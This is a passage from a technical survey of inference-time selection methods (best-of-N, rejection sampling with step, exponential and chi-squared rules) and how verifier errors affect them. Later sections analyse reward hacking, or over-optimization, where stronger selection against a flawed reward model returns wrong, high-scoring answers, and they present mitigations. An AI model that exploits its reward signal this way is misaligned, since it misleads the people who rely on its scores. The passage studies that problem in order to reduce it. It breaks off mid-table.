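Each solution adds, on average, 0.244 to the correct answer's weighted total and 0.156 to the wrong one's, so with enough solutions the correct answer wins. But solutions that score 0.1 or 0.4 are more often wrong than right, and weighted voting still counts them in favour of their answers. The threshold removes them and leaves the solutions that score 0.8, among which correct ones outnumber wrong ones by four to one.

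These figures assume that the verifier's mistakes on different solutions are independent. In practice, a verifier that gives one wrong solution a high score may well do the same for every other solution with the same mistake, and then pooling helps less. The order could also change with other scores, or if wrong solutions rarely agreed.

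## What is held equal when rules are compared

With calibrated scores, the step rule is the most accurate acceptance rule for a given average number of draws, and the exponential rule is the most accurate for a given KL divergence from the generator. The choice of what to hold equal may therefore determine which rule performs best in an experiment.

### Three limits on the same quantity

Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the generator writes text $y$, and $Q(y)$ the probability that the whole method returns it. Their ratio is the text's growth factor:

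$$g(y) = \frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}$$

A growth factor of 2 means a text appears twice as often as it would without selection, and 0 means it never appears. The growth factor always averages 1 over the generator's texts, so raising it for some texts lowers it for others.

The aim is to maximize the average score of the output, $\sum_y P(y)\,g(y)\,s(y)$. Without a limit, the solution is to return only the highest-scoring text. Three common limits prevent this:

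- A cap on growth requires $g(y) \le M$ for every text.
- A cap on KL divergence limits $\sum_y Q(y) \ln g(y)$, the average logarithm of the growth factor over the output.
- A cap on chi-squared divergence limits $\frac{1}{2}\sum_y P(y)(g(y)-1)^2$. This equals half of the output's average growth factor minus one half, so it limits the plain average.

In all three cases, probability given to one text must come from others. Let $\alpha$ be the score lost per unit of probability taken from them. Moving probability to a text with score $s$ then gains $s - \alpha$ per unit, before counting the effect on the limit.

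**A cap on growth gives a step rule.** The gain $s - \alpha$ doesn't depend on how much probability the text already has, so the growth factor should rise to $M$ if the gain is positive and fall to 0 if it is negative. Only texts that score exactly $\alpha$ can have a factor in between. The texts at the cap supply all of the output, so they must make up a share $1/M$ of what the generator writes. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) gives a full proof, including random selection among texts tied at the cutoff. It starts from a penalty on growth above $M$ and shows that this has the same solution as a strict cap if the penalty is at least as large as the range of the scores. A smaller penalty can lead to a more complicated solution.

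**A cap on KL divergence gives an exponential rule.** Let $\beta$ be the score that one unit of divergence is worth. The divergence is the average of $g \ln g$ over the generator's texts, and the derivative of $g \ln g$ is $\ln g + 1$. At the best growth factor, the gain equals the cost:

$$s - \alpha = \beta(\ln g + 1), \qquad \text{so} \qquad g = e^{(s - \alpha)/\beta - 1}$$

The growth factor is therefore proportional to $e^{s/\beta}$, which gives the tilted distribution from the previous section. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* caps the divergence instead of penalizing it, and $\beta$ is then the value that makes the divergence equal to the cap. No text disappears completely, because $\ln g$ goes to minus infinity as $g$ approaches 0, so giving an excluded text a tiny share lowers the divergence penalty by more than it lowers the average score.

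**A cap on chi-squared divergence gives a rule that is zero up to a cutoff and linear above it.** The derivative of $\frac{1}{2}(g-1)^2$ is $g - 1$, so the balance is now $s - \alpha = \beta(g - 1)$. Writing $\lambda$ for $\alpha - \beta$ and ruling out negative growth factors gives

$$g = \max\left(0, \frac{s - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) aim to sample from this distribution in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. Because the derivative at $g = 0$ is finite (−1), a low enough score can exclude a text altogether.

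Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the largest growth factor is 4. The step rule excludes everything below 0.75 and gives the rest a growth factor of 4. The chi-squared rule excludes everything below 0.5, and above that its growth factor rises linearly to 4 at a score of 1. The exponential rule gives a score of 0 a growth factor of 0.08, which curves upward to 4 at a score of 1.

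### Why equal draws means a cap on growth

Rejection sampling with acceptance rule $w$ returns text $y$ with probability $P(y)\,w(s(y))/Z$, so it multiplies the text's original probability by a growth factor of $w(s(y))/Z$. Because an acceptance probability can't exceed 1, no growth factor can exceed $1/Z$, the expected number of draws. Conversely, if a distribution's largest growth factor is $M$, a program can sample from it exactly by accepting each candidate with probability $g/M$, where $g$ is the candidate's growth factor. This takes $M$ draws on average. *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (Verine, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proves this equivalence in work on image generators.

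Choosing the best rule for a given expected number of draws is therefore the first of the three problems, and the step rule solves it. If the chance of being correct rises with the score, the step rule also maximizes accuracy, because it uses only the order of the candidates, and replacing each score with that chance leaves the order unchanged.

The other two rules depend on the size of the scores. Under a KL cap, the most accurate rule is exponential in the probability of being correct. If the verifier outputs the square of that probability, a rule that is exponential in the score is no longer exponential in the probability. A step rule that keeps the same share of candidates still makes the same decisions as it would using the probability itself.

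The next table compares rules at 2.5 expected draws each. It uses the worked example, where 40% of candidates score 0.1, 30% score 0.4 and 30% score 0.8, and all the scores are calibrated.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Constant, keeping 40% of candidates | 40.0% |
| Best-of-2 or best-of-3, chosen by coin flip | 60.0% |
| Linear, $w(s) = s$ | 61.0% |
| Exponential, inverse temperature 3.67 | 67.7% |
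| Step, keeping every 0.8 and a third of the 0.4s | 70.0% |

Two of these rules waste draws. The constant rule rejects 60% of candidates at random, so its output is the same as a single draw. The highest score is 0.8, so the linear rule accepts even the highest-scoring candidates only 80% of the time. Dividing its acceptance probabilities by 0.8 gives the same output, 61% correct, with only two draws. A step rule with two draws is 64% correct, so without the wasted draws the linear rule trails by three points instead of nine.

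The table has no separate row for the chi-squared rule because here it is the same as the step rule. With $\lambda = 0.2$, it also keeps every 0.8, a third of the 0.4s and none of the 0.1s. The two rules differ on the evenly spread scores. At an average of four draws, the mean output score is 0.875 for the step rule, 0.833 for the chi-squared rule, 0.800 for best-of-4 and 0.765 for the exponential rule.

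If those scores are percentiles, the mean is also the win rate, the chance that the output scores higher than a fresh answer from the generator. Sriraman and Block calculate that the step rule has a win rate of $1 - 1/(2M)$ with $M$ expected draws. Best-of-$N$ has a win rate of $N/(N+1)$, so it needs $2M - 1$ draws to match. For example, the step rule reaches 87.5% with an average of four draws, and best-of-$N$ needs seven. Sriraman and Block also prove that a well-tuned best-of-$N$ is optimal for win rate, but only up to constant and logarithmic factors, so their result is consistent with best-of-$N$ needing about twice as many draws.

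The exponential rule can need many more draws than in these examples. With $\beta = 0.2$ and scores between 0 and 1, its largest growth factor approaches $e^5 \approx 148$ if high scores are rare enough, so exact sampling would take up to about 148 draws on average. The chi-squared rule with the same $\beta$ never needs more than 6 on average, although equal $\beta$ doesn't mean equally strong selection. Huang and colleagues give this difference as one reason for preferring the chi-squared penalty.

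### Matching KL divergence instead

The step rule with 2.5 expected draws returns a 0.8 in 75% of cases and a 0.4 in the other 25%. The growth factors are 2.5 and 0.83, so the KL divergence from the generator is

$$0.75 \ln 2.5 + 0.25 \ln 0.83 = 0.64$$

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. An exponential rule with the same divergence is more accurate, but it also takes more draws.

| Rule | Expected draws | KL | Chi-squared | Accuracy |
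|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 2.50 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 70.0% |
| Exponential, same draws | 2.50 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 67.7% |
| Exponential, same chi-squared | 2.57 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 68.9% |
| Exponential, same KL | 2.77 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 72.0% |
| Step with 2.77 draws | 2.77 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 73.2% |

At equal KL divergence, the exponential rule leads the step rule by two points. It still returns an output scored 0.1 in about 4% of cases, which lowers its divergence considerably and leaves room to return an output scored 0.8 in 83% of cases, compared with 75% for the step rule. If the step rule is also allowed 2.77 draws, it leads again by 1.2 points, but with a larger divergence.

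The choice matters more when selection is gentle. Best-of-3 is right 64.4% of the time and has a divergence of 0.38 nats. At the same divergence, an exponential rule is right 65.1% of the time, but a step rule is right only 58.3% of the time. To keep the divergence that low, the step rule must accept every candidate that scores 0.4 or more and a few that score 0.1. It takes 1.6 draws on average, about half as many as best-of-3.

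A chart of score against KL divergence therefore puts step rules at a disadvantage unrelated to compute. Such charts can also overstate the divergence of best-of-N. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* notes that earlier work took this divergence to be exactly $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which later work showed to be an upper bound. For three draws the formula gives 0.43 nats, but the true value in the example is lower because candidates often tie.

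Holding KL divergence equal makes sense if the developer wants the output to stay close to what the generator would normally write, but not if the developer only wants to limit the number of samples drawn.

### When the aim is to match a target

Draws can also be the limit when the aim is something other than a high score. Verine and colleagues start from a target distribution $P^*$ and ask which acceptance rule comes closest to it with an average of at most $K$ draws. The answer is

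$$w(y) = \min\left(1, c\,\frac{P^*(y)}{P(y)}\right)$$

with $c$ set so that the rule accepts $1/K$ of all candidates. The same rule is best for a whole family of distance measures, including KL divergence in either direction. With $c = 1$, it has the form of the acceptance test in speculative decoding.

Suppose the target is the tilted distribution with an inverse temperature of 5, which takes 2.84 draws to sample exactly, and the budget is two draws. The capped rule accepts every candidate scored 0.8, 51% of those scored 0.4 and 11% of those scored 0.1. Its output is right 61.2% of the time, less than the step rule's 64%, but it is close to the target, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from target to output. The step rule's divergence is infinite because it never returns a candidate scored 0.1, and such candidates make up 3% of the target. A gentler exponential rule that also takes two draws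 has a divergence of 0.16 nats, so the capped rule, though optimal, is only slightly better in this case.

*Jackpot* (2026) applies the same rule to single tokens in reinforcement learning, where one model writes the text used to train a different model. The aim is to make that text resemble what the model being trained would have written, so a step rule on quality would be unsuitable.

### Scores with only two values

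The choice of limit matters much less when the verifier reports only pass or fail. All passing texts then share one score and all failing texts share another, so all three limits lead to the same type of rule, and rules can differ only in how strongly they favour the passing texts.

Under a KL penalty, a passing text has weight $e^{1/\beta}$ and a failing one has weight 1. If $Z$ is the share of the generator's texts that pass, the share of the output that passes is

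$$\frac{Z e^{1/\beta}}{Z e^{1/\beta} + 1 - Z}$$

Suppose the verifier in the example reports a pass for scores of 0.8 and a fail for the rest, so $Z = 0.3$. The passing share of the output is 54% at $\beta = 1$, 98.5% at $\beta = 0.2$ and almost 100% at $\beta = 0.1$. The probabilities of all passing texts grow by the same factor, so these texts keep the proportions they had under the generator. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the output distribution converges to exactly that of rejection sampling with a hard threshold, and the divergence levels off at $\ln(1/0.3) = 1.20$ nats.

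This is why reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward approaches rejection sampling as its penalty shrinks to zero. Dorner and colleagues suggest that this explains why, in an experiment by Xiong and colleagues, training a model on its own accepted answers was competitive with reinforcement learning on the same reward. The result doesn't hold for a reward that uses the raw score, because shrinking the penalty to zero then removes the variety among passing texts.

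### What "similar compute" can mean

The derivations above measure compute in average draws, but experiments use several other measures.

| Held equal | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Candidates generated | Their length and the cost of scoring them |
| Tokens | Text that the models write, and sometimes text they read | The size of each model |
| FLOPs | Arithmetic operations | Memory access and idle hardware |
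| Verifier calls | Candidates scored | Generation and the size of the verifier |
| Waiting time | Time until the user has an answer | How much hardware runs in parallel |

Dorner et al. and Huang et al. both compare methods by number of samples, without separately counting the compute used to score each one. This is fair when every method uses the same generator and verifier, because each sample then takes the same compute, but it is misleading when comparing verifiers. On GSM8K, Dorner et al. found that 4B and 32B verifiers tied when there were few samples, with each verifier writing five checks of every answer from a 1.7B generator. If each check is as long as the answer, and the compute for reading is ignored, generating and checking one sample takes about 13 times as many operations as generation alone with the smaller verifier and about 95 times as many with the larger one. With few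 samples, the smaller verifier therefore gives the same accuracy for less than a seventh of the compute.

Equal sample counts don't guarantee equal token counts either. On a single prompt, the same expected number of draws gives the same expected number of tokens, because expected tokens equal expected draws times the average length of a candidate. This holds even if accepted answers are shorter than rejected ones. Across prompts, token counts can differ because rejection sampling makes more draws on hard prompts, where answers are often longer. Suppose an easy prompt takes 1.2 draws of 100 tokens and a hard one takes 4.8 draws of 1,000 tokens. Rejection sampling then averages three draws per prompt, the same as best-of-3, but it generates 2,460 tokens per prompt, compared with 1,650 for best-of-3. Even best-of-4 would generate only 2,200.

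Another choice is whether to match the average or the maximum number of draws, since some runs of rejection sampling take far more than the average. Huang and colleagues match the maximum in one comparison, which they call compute-normalized. Best-of-N always generates 8,192 responses, while their own method stops at the first acceptance or after 8,192 responses, so it can generate far fewer on average.

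Some methods also use draws before they can accept anything. *Uniform Race* (2026) counts these draws toward a fixed maximum when it analyses a rejection method by Rohatgi and colleagues. That method uses one set of draws to estimate the scale of its weights, an equally large set as candidates, and one last draw that it returns if it has rejected every candidate. With a maximum of 25 draws, it has only 12 candidates to accept or reject, whereas a step rule with a known cutoff could use all 25.

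The worked example shows how the ranking depends on this choice. In each row, a different quantity may not exceed three.

| Limited to three | Rejection sampling | Best-of-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average draws | 76.0% | 64.4% |
| Maximum draws, with a blank if none passes | 56.2% | 64.4% |
| Maximum draws, with the highest scorer if none passes | 64.4% | 64.4% |

The second row uses a cutoff of 0.4, which is better than 0.8 for so few draws. The third uses 0.8. Under a strict maximum of three draws, no rule can have a higher average score than best-of-3, because best-of-3 takes the highest score from any batch of three. Sriraman and Block rely on the same fact in their proof. Rejection sampling can at best match that average while saving some draws. Its 12-point lead in the first row depends on continuing past three draws on unlucky runs.

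If waiting time is the limit and hardware is plentiful, best-of-10 is more accurate instead. In the time it takes to generate one answer, it generates ten candidates in parallel and reaches 78.9% accuracy, while drawing one candidate at a time reaches 40%.

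## When high scores are wrong

At equal expected draws, a soft rule can be more accurate than a step rule only if some high scores are less reliable than lower ones. Random noise in the scores weakens every rule but doesn't change how the rules rank. A common argument for soft rules is that verifiers make mistakes, so a program shouldn't trust any one score completely. Liao and colleagues suggested that a smooth rule might cope better with a noisy verifier, and Khalaf and colleagues recommend soft selection as a hedge against scores that are high but misleading.

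### Random noise

Suppose the verifier in the worked example fails half the time, and each failure produces a random score drawn with the same frequencies as its normal scores. Candidates that score 0.8 are then right 60% of the time instead of 80%, because half of these scores are real and the other half are assigned at random to candidates that are right 40% of the time on average. By the same calculation, candidates that score 0.4 are right 40% of the time, and those that score 0.1 are right 25% of the time. The table compares the rules at 2.5 expected draws.

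| Rule | Calibrated scores | Half the scores random |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Linear | 61.0% | 50.5% |
| Exponential | 67.7% | 53.9% |
| Step | 70.0% | 55.0% |

The noise halves every rule's gain over the generator and reduces the step rule's lead over the exponential rule from 2.3 points to 1.1.

This holds for any noise, as long as a higher score still means a higher chance of being correct, because the earlier swap argument depends only on that condition.

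Some noise breaks this condition. Suppose correct answers have a true quality of 1, wrong answers have a true quality of 0, and the verifier adds a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a higher score is always better evidence of correctness. The Cauchy distribution produces extreme values far more often. With Cauchy errors of scale 1, a score of 1.6 is 2.6 times as likely for a correct answer as for a wrong one, but a score of 10 is only 1.2 times as likely, because a score that high mostly reflects a large error. If the generator is right 40% of the time, answers that score 1.6 are right 64% of the time, while answers that score 10 are right only 45% of the time.

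### When the top scores are the least reliable

Now suppose that answers scored 0.8 are right only 5% of the time, perhaps because they share a mistake that raises the verifier's score. The other scores stay calibrated, and the generator's accuracy falls to 17.5%. The rules again take 2.5 draws on average.

| Rule | Share of output scoring 0.8 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 30% | 17.5% |
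| Linear | 60% | 16.0% |
| Step, keeping every 0.8 and a third of the 0.4s | 75% | 13.8% |
| Exponential | 75% | 11.4% |
| Keeping every 0.4 and a quarter of the 0.1s | 0% | 32.5% |

The constant rule now beats the linear rule, which beats the step rule. The linear rule beats the step rule only because it returns fewer 0.8s. Softness doesn't explain the result, because the exponential rule is also soft and does worst of all. It returns as many 0.8s as the step rule and more 0.1s.

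Fixing the number of draws also makes the step rule less accurate, because it forces the cutoff too high. A cutoff of 0.4 gives 22.5% accuracy and takes only 1.67 draws on average. No rule that favours higher scores can be more accurate here, however many draws it takes, because any such rule is a mixture of step rules and its accuracy is a weighted average of theirs. For example, the linear rule gets 25% of its output from a cutoff of 0.1, 45% from 0.4 and 30% from 0.8. Those cutoffs have accuracies of 17.5%, 22.5% and 5%, so the linear rule's accuracy is 16%.

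The best single cutoff is therefore at least as accurate as any soft rule that favours higher scores, whatever errors the verifier makes. A soft rule is a useful hedge when the developer doesn't know which cutoff is best. In this example, it is more accurate than a cutoff at 0.8, which gets 5%, but less accurate than a cutoff at 0.4, which gets 22.5%.

A better remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to replace each score with its true success rate, if the developer has enough labelled answers to do so. The score of 0.8 becomes 0.05 and the other two stay the same. A step rule on the corrected scores keeps the 0.4s first and then some of the 0.1s, which gives 32.5%.

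### Over-optimization in best-of-N

Smaller flaws at the top of the score range are harder to notice. Suppose the scores are calibrated as before, except that 1% of the generator's candidates are wrong answers that score 0.95, and the group scoring 0.1 is smaller by the same amount. A single candidate is right 39.9% of the time. Best-of-N accuracy rises to 71.7% at N = 8, then falls to 48.4% at N = 50 and 29.3% at N = 100. From N = 70, it is less accurate than a single candidate. Accuracy falls because larger batches are more likely to contain at least one of the wrong answers that score 0.95, and at N = 100 the chance is 63%.

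Researchers call it over-optimization or reward hacking when stronger selection keeps raising the verifier's score while the true quality falls. The next table compares the rules on the same candidates.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, the best choice of N | 71.7% |
| Best-of-100 | 29.3% |
| Exponential, inverse temperature 7 | 70.8% |
| Step, cutoff 0.8 | 77.4% |

Even close to its best setting, the exponential rule does worse here than a plain cutoff. It gives a score of 0.95 almost three times the weight of a score of 0.8, while the cutoff treats the two alike. So the wrong answers scoring 0.95 make up 8% of the exponential rule's output, compared with 3% of the cutoff's. A badly placed cutoff would do much worse, since a cutoff of 0.9 accepts only wrong answers.

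Khalaf and colleagues compare over-optimization to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to exceed the item's value. But adding candidates doesn't necessarily make best-of-N worse, even if the gap between score and quality grows. For example, when half the scores are random, an answer scored 0.8 is right only 60% of the time, yet best-of-N accuracy still rises with N towards 60%.

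The same paper defines the hacking threshold as the strength of selection beyond which true quality declines. It also gives a theorem that, as selection strengthens, true quality either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. As printed, the theorem covers any bounded measure of true quality, but it fails for some of them. Suppose the bottom half of candidates by score are wrong, those between the 50th and 90th percentiles are right, those from there to the 99.9th are wrong, and the top 0.1% are right. Best-of-N then picks a right candidate 40% of the time with one candidate, 61% with three, 5% with 45 and 63% with 1,000, so true quality has two turning points. For best-of-N, the theorem's conclusion holds if true quality rises with the score and then falls.

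The paper's tuning method, HedgeTune, uses a sample with both verifier scores and true quality to find the best selection strength. It can tune the temperature of soft best-of-N, the mean of best-of-Poisson or the number of candidates in ordinary best-of-N. Hedging doesn't require a soft rule, so stopping at eight candidates in the example above also counts.

### How a small average error can do large damage

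A verifier that is accurate on average can still fail badly when it is used to pick one response from many. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang et al.) measures a verifier's error as $\varepsilon^2$, the mean squared difference between score and true quality across the generator's responses. If the generator writes a worthless response once in 10,000 attempts and the verifier gives it a perfect score of 1, that response adds only 0.0001 to $\varepsilon^2$. But if no other response scores as high, best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time.

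The growth factor $g(y)$ from the previous section, which is how many times more often a method returns text $y$ than the generator writes it, explains the difference. Let $\Delta(y)$ be the size of the verifier's error on $y$. The average error over the method's output is

$$\sum_y P(y)\,g(y)\,\Delta(y) \le \sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C = \sum_y P(y)\,g(y)^2$$

where $P(y)$ is the generator's probability for $y$. The quantity $C$ is the average growth factor over the output, and Huang and colleagues call it the coverage coefficient. A large $C$ means that the output relies on texts the generator rarely writes, where a small $\varepsilon^2$ guarantees little.

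They also prove that no selection method can avoid this problem entirely. For any method and any $C \ge 16$, there is some combination of true quality and verifier scores where the method falls short of an ideal policy with coverage coefficient at most $C$ by at least $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C = 16$, that shortfall is at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, however many candidates the method draws.

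For best-of-N with scores between 0 and 1, the upper bound on the shortfall is, apart from constants,

$$\frac{C \ln(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

As the batch grows, the left-hand term shrinks because the batch is more likely to contain a good response, and the right-hand term grows because the batch is also more likely to contain a bad response with a high score. With the best choice of $N$, the guaranteed shortfall is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the theoretical limit is proportional to $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ is 0.01, ten times larger than $\varepsilon$.

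Huang and colleagues construct problems on which best-of-N does this badly, so the gap isn't just a weakness of the proof. But those are worst cases, and tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal when the ideal policy's largest growth factor is close to its average. This is true of right-or-wrong tasks, because a policy that returns only correct answers, in the generator's own proportions, multiplies the probability of each by the same factor, one over the generator's accuracy.

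The inequality above also gives a guarantee for a hard threshold. A step rule that accepts the top $1/M$ of candidates by score has a coverage coefficient of $M$, and no policy with growth factors up to $M$ has a higher average score. The rule's true quality is therefore at most $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + \sqrt{M\varepsilon^2}$ below that of any such policy, where $C$ is the other policy's coefficient. If the generator is right 40% of the time and the rule accepts the top 40%, the rule falls short of perfect accuracy by at most about $3.2\varepsilon$. This bound is of the same order as the theoretical limit, but the rule has to accept the right share of candidates on each prompt.

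### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues designed an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism that meets the limit more generally. It uses the chi-squared rule from the previous section, which gives no weight to scores below a cutoff $\lambda$ and linearly increasing weight above it. The setting $\beta$ controls how cautious the rule is. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The generator writes $N$ responses, and the verifier scores them.
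2. The program finds the cutoff $\lambda$ at which the average of $\max(0, (s - \lambda)/\beta)$ over these responses is 1.
3. The program goes through another $N$ responses in order and accepts each with probability $\max(0, (s-\lambda)/(s_{\max}-\lambda))$, where $s_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the score.
4. It returns the first response it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one extra response without any selection.

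Suppose ten responses have scores in the same proportions as the original worked example: four of 0.1, three of 0.4 and three of 0.8. Let $\beta$ be 0.24. The program first computes the cutoff as if every response gets positive weight, which gives the mean score minus $\beta$, or 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16. But the four responses that score 0.1 fall below this cutoff, so they can't have positive weight. The program drops them and solves again with the other six, which gives $(0.36 - 0.24)/0.6 = 0.20$. This cutoff lies between 0.1 and 0.4, so it is the solution.

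With an upper bound of 1, the program accepts 75% of the responses that score 0.8, 25% of those that score 0.4 and none that score 0.1. It accepts 30% of responses overall, so the acceptance stage needs 3.3 draws on average. If the scores are calibrated, 70% of accepted responses are correct.

In Best-of-N, $N$ sets both the number of candidates drawn and the strength of selection. As $N$ rises, the growth factor of a rare high-scoring text can approach $N$. InferenceTimePessimism separates the two. It caps every text's growth factor at $(s_{\max}-\lambda)/\beta$, which is at most $1 + 1/\beta$ for scores between 0 and 1. A larger $N$ only improves the estimate of $\lambda$ and makes the program less likely to accept nothing.

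In the example with wrong answers scoring 0.95, the algorithm's accuracy approaches 76.5% as $N$ grows if $\beta = 0.12$, while best-of-N's accuracy approaches 0%. The rule's cutoff of 0.42 helps by removing the weaker answers, and its linear part helps by giving a score of 0.95 only 1.4 times the weight of a score of 0.8. A plain cutoff of 0.8 does slightly better, at 77.4%, because it weights both scores equally.

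The guarantee is that, once $N$ is large enough for the chosen $\beta$, the shortfall from an ideal policy with coefficient $C$ is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

A large $\beta$ makes the selection depend too little on the score, which raises the middle term, while a small $\beta$ makes it depend too much, which raises the last term. Setting $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$ balances the two terms and gives a shortfall proportional to $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which matches the theoretical limit apart from a constant factor.

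Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs about $1/\varepsilon$ draws to reach the limit, or 1,000 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. Tuned best-of-N uses about 100. Huang and colleagues prove that any method that reaches the limit needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ draws. The ideal $\beta$ depends on $\varepsilon$ and $C$, which a developer usually doesn't know. The guarantee only sets a minimum quality, so quality that starts above it can still fall as $N$ grows.

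They add that exponential weighting can fail to reach this guarantee whatever the temperature. So the standard soft rule for staying close to the generator isn't the safest one against verifier errors.

### Experiments with four reward models

Huang and colleagues compared their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, with best-of-8,192 on GSM8K, 512 problems from MATH, and college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. For each prompt they generated about 20,000 responses and drew 50 random subsets from them. The four reward models, from smallest to largest, were OASST, Gemma-RM, Llama-RM and Armo-RM. The table gives the percent change in GSM8K accuracy relative to a single response, with InferenceTimePessimism before each slash and best-of-8,192 after it.

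| Generator | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | Armo-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| Phi-3-Small | 0.3 / −3.1 | 1.3 / 1.2 | 5.4 / 5.7 | 4.8 / 5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.2 / −12.1 | 25.4 / 22.5 | 57.3 / 58.3 | 53.2 / 63.7 |
| Llama-3-3B | 5.2 / −4.4 | 14.4 / 11.5 | 27.5 / 27.4 | 29.7 / 30.5 |

With OASST as the reward model, best-of-8,192 did worse than no selection for every generator, and InferenceTimePessimism avoided the loss. With Armo-RM as the reward model, best-of-8,192 beat InferenceTimePessimism for every generator, and its lead with Mistral-7B was far larger than the reported margins of error. On MATH, Mistral-7B with OASST gained 10% under InferenceTimePessimism and lost 20% under best-of-8,192. Most other differences on MATH, and all differences on MMLU, were too small to distinguish from noise.

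The comparison gives InferenceTimePessimism an advantage, because its results use the best $\beta$ for each case while $N$ stays at 8,192. Huang and colleagues found that best-of-N performed about as well when $N$ was well chosen. They attribute this to the tasks scoring answers only as right or wrong, the case where theory predicts that tuned best-of-N is near-optimal. They expect a larger difference on tasks such as grading whole proofs.

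On one GSM8K question scored with Armo-RM, the highest-scoring correct answers scored above every wrong answer, so picking the top-scoring answer from a large enough batch would always give a correct result. In such a case, a cautious rule only reduces accuracy. The choice of rule therefore depends on whether the highest-scoring answers are correct, which a developer can check only with labelled answers.

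In further tests on Mistral-7B, InferenceTimePessimism over-optimized less than best-of-N over a range of $\beta$ values, though avoiding over-optimization entirely usually required tuning. With a small $\beta$, accuracy still dipped slightly. When InferenceTimePessimism accepted no responses, the experiments used best-of-N instead, which happened more often when both $\beta$ and the batch were small.

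These experiments compare a partly soft rule with picking the highest scorer. They don't include a plain threshold, which would also have limited the weight of the highest scores.

### Verifier error under a limit on coverage

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* studies verifiers that only pass or fail an answer. It measures their accuracy by Youden's index, $J$, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. If a program resamples until an answer passes, its gain over the generator simplifies to

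$$A - \pi = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)J}{Z}$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the returned answers, $\pi$ is the generator's accuracy and $Z$ is the share of candidates that pass. In the example where answers scored 0.8 are right only 5% of the time, $J$ is 0.21 at a cutoff of 0.4 and −0.26 at a cutoff of 0.8. The lower cutoff gains 5 points, and the higher one loses 12.5. A developer with labelled answers can therefore tell from the sign of $J$ whether a given cutoff helps at all.

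The paper also caps the coverage coefficient of the output. Resampling until a pass has a coefficient of $1/Z$, which can exceed the cap. With the original calibrated scores and a cutoff of 0.8, for example, the coefficient is 3.33. To meet a cap of 2 here, the paper's method accepts every pass and a random 13.7% of the failures. Accuracy is then 66.2% with 2.5 draws, compared with 80% and 3.3 draws when resampling until a pass. With a pass-or-fail score, this method is the step rule for 2.5 draws, accepting at random among the failures because they tie at the lower score.

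As the cap loosens, the shortfall from the best policy the cap allows can rise before it falls. In this example, the shortfall is 23 points at a cap of 2, because a perfect verifier would gain more from the same cap. It peaks at 28 points at a cap of 2.5, then drops to 20 at 3.33 and stays there. At caps of 3.33 and above, the capped method is identical to the strict rule, and the remaining shortfall comes from the verifier's errors.

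Simulations with Qwen3 models followed the predicted curves closely. For the 1.7B model, the number of draws levelled off at about eight with an imperfect verifier and six with an exact one. The capped method requires the value of $Z$, which developers usually don't know, and wrong values changed its results. The study directly compares a strict rule with a softer one. The softer rule's advantage is that it respects the cap, and it offers no gain in accuracy to a developer who doesn't need a cap.

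### Correcting the score

Other methods are meant to make the score more reliable without changing the selection rule. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes over-optimization to responses that differ from those the reward model scores reliably. It adds a form of pessimism to best-of-N. In its main comparison, the modified version kept improving as N grew, while standard best-of-N improved and then got worse.

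In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang and colleagues combine the reward $s(y)$ with the generator's probability $P(y)$. They weight each text in proportion to $P(y)^{\alpha}e^{\beta s(y)}$, where $\beta$ is now an inverse temperature. Raising $\alpha$ above 1, which they call tempering, favours texts to which the generator already assigns high probability. They extend the method to several models by adding up the models' log-probabilities or rewards, each with its own weight, and fit these weights to maximize accuracy on about 200 questions with known answers.

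The weights can correct even a badly misleading reward. Wang and colleagues gave multiple-choice science questions to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images and text, and paired it with an artificial reward whose accuracy they controlled. Sampling from the model alone was right 63.4% of the time, and always taking its most probable answer was right 66.1% of the time. The fitted combination was generally better than either the model or the reward alone. When the reward was right less than about 40% of the time, an answer it favoured was probably wrong, so the fitted $\beta$ became negative, a correction that no rule favouring higher scores can make.

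Combining models helps most when they make different mistakes. In the paper's two-answer setting, described earlier, a single model was right 84% of the time. Four independent models with the same accuracy would together be right 98% of the time. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, four models reach 90%, and an unlimited number reach only 92%. Adding a second verifier trained on similar data may therefore give little protection.

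### Direct comparisons of hard and soft selection

Wang and colleagues also compared hard and soft selection on GSM8K. One of four language models generated up to 200 candidates per question, and the program scored them with a fitted combination of all four models' log-probabilities. Soft selection then drew a candidate at random according to its weight, while hard selection took the one with the highest combined score. The table gives average accuracy over batch sizes from 20 to 200.

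| Generator | Single answer | Soft draw | Highest scorer | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 60.1% | 62.8% | 59.4% |
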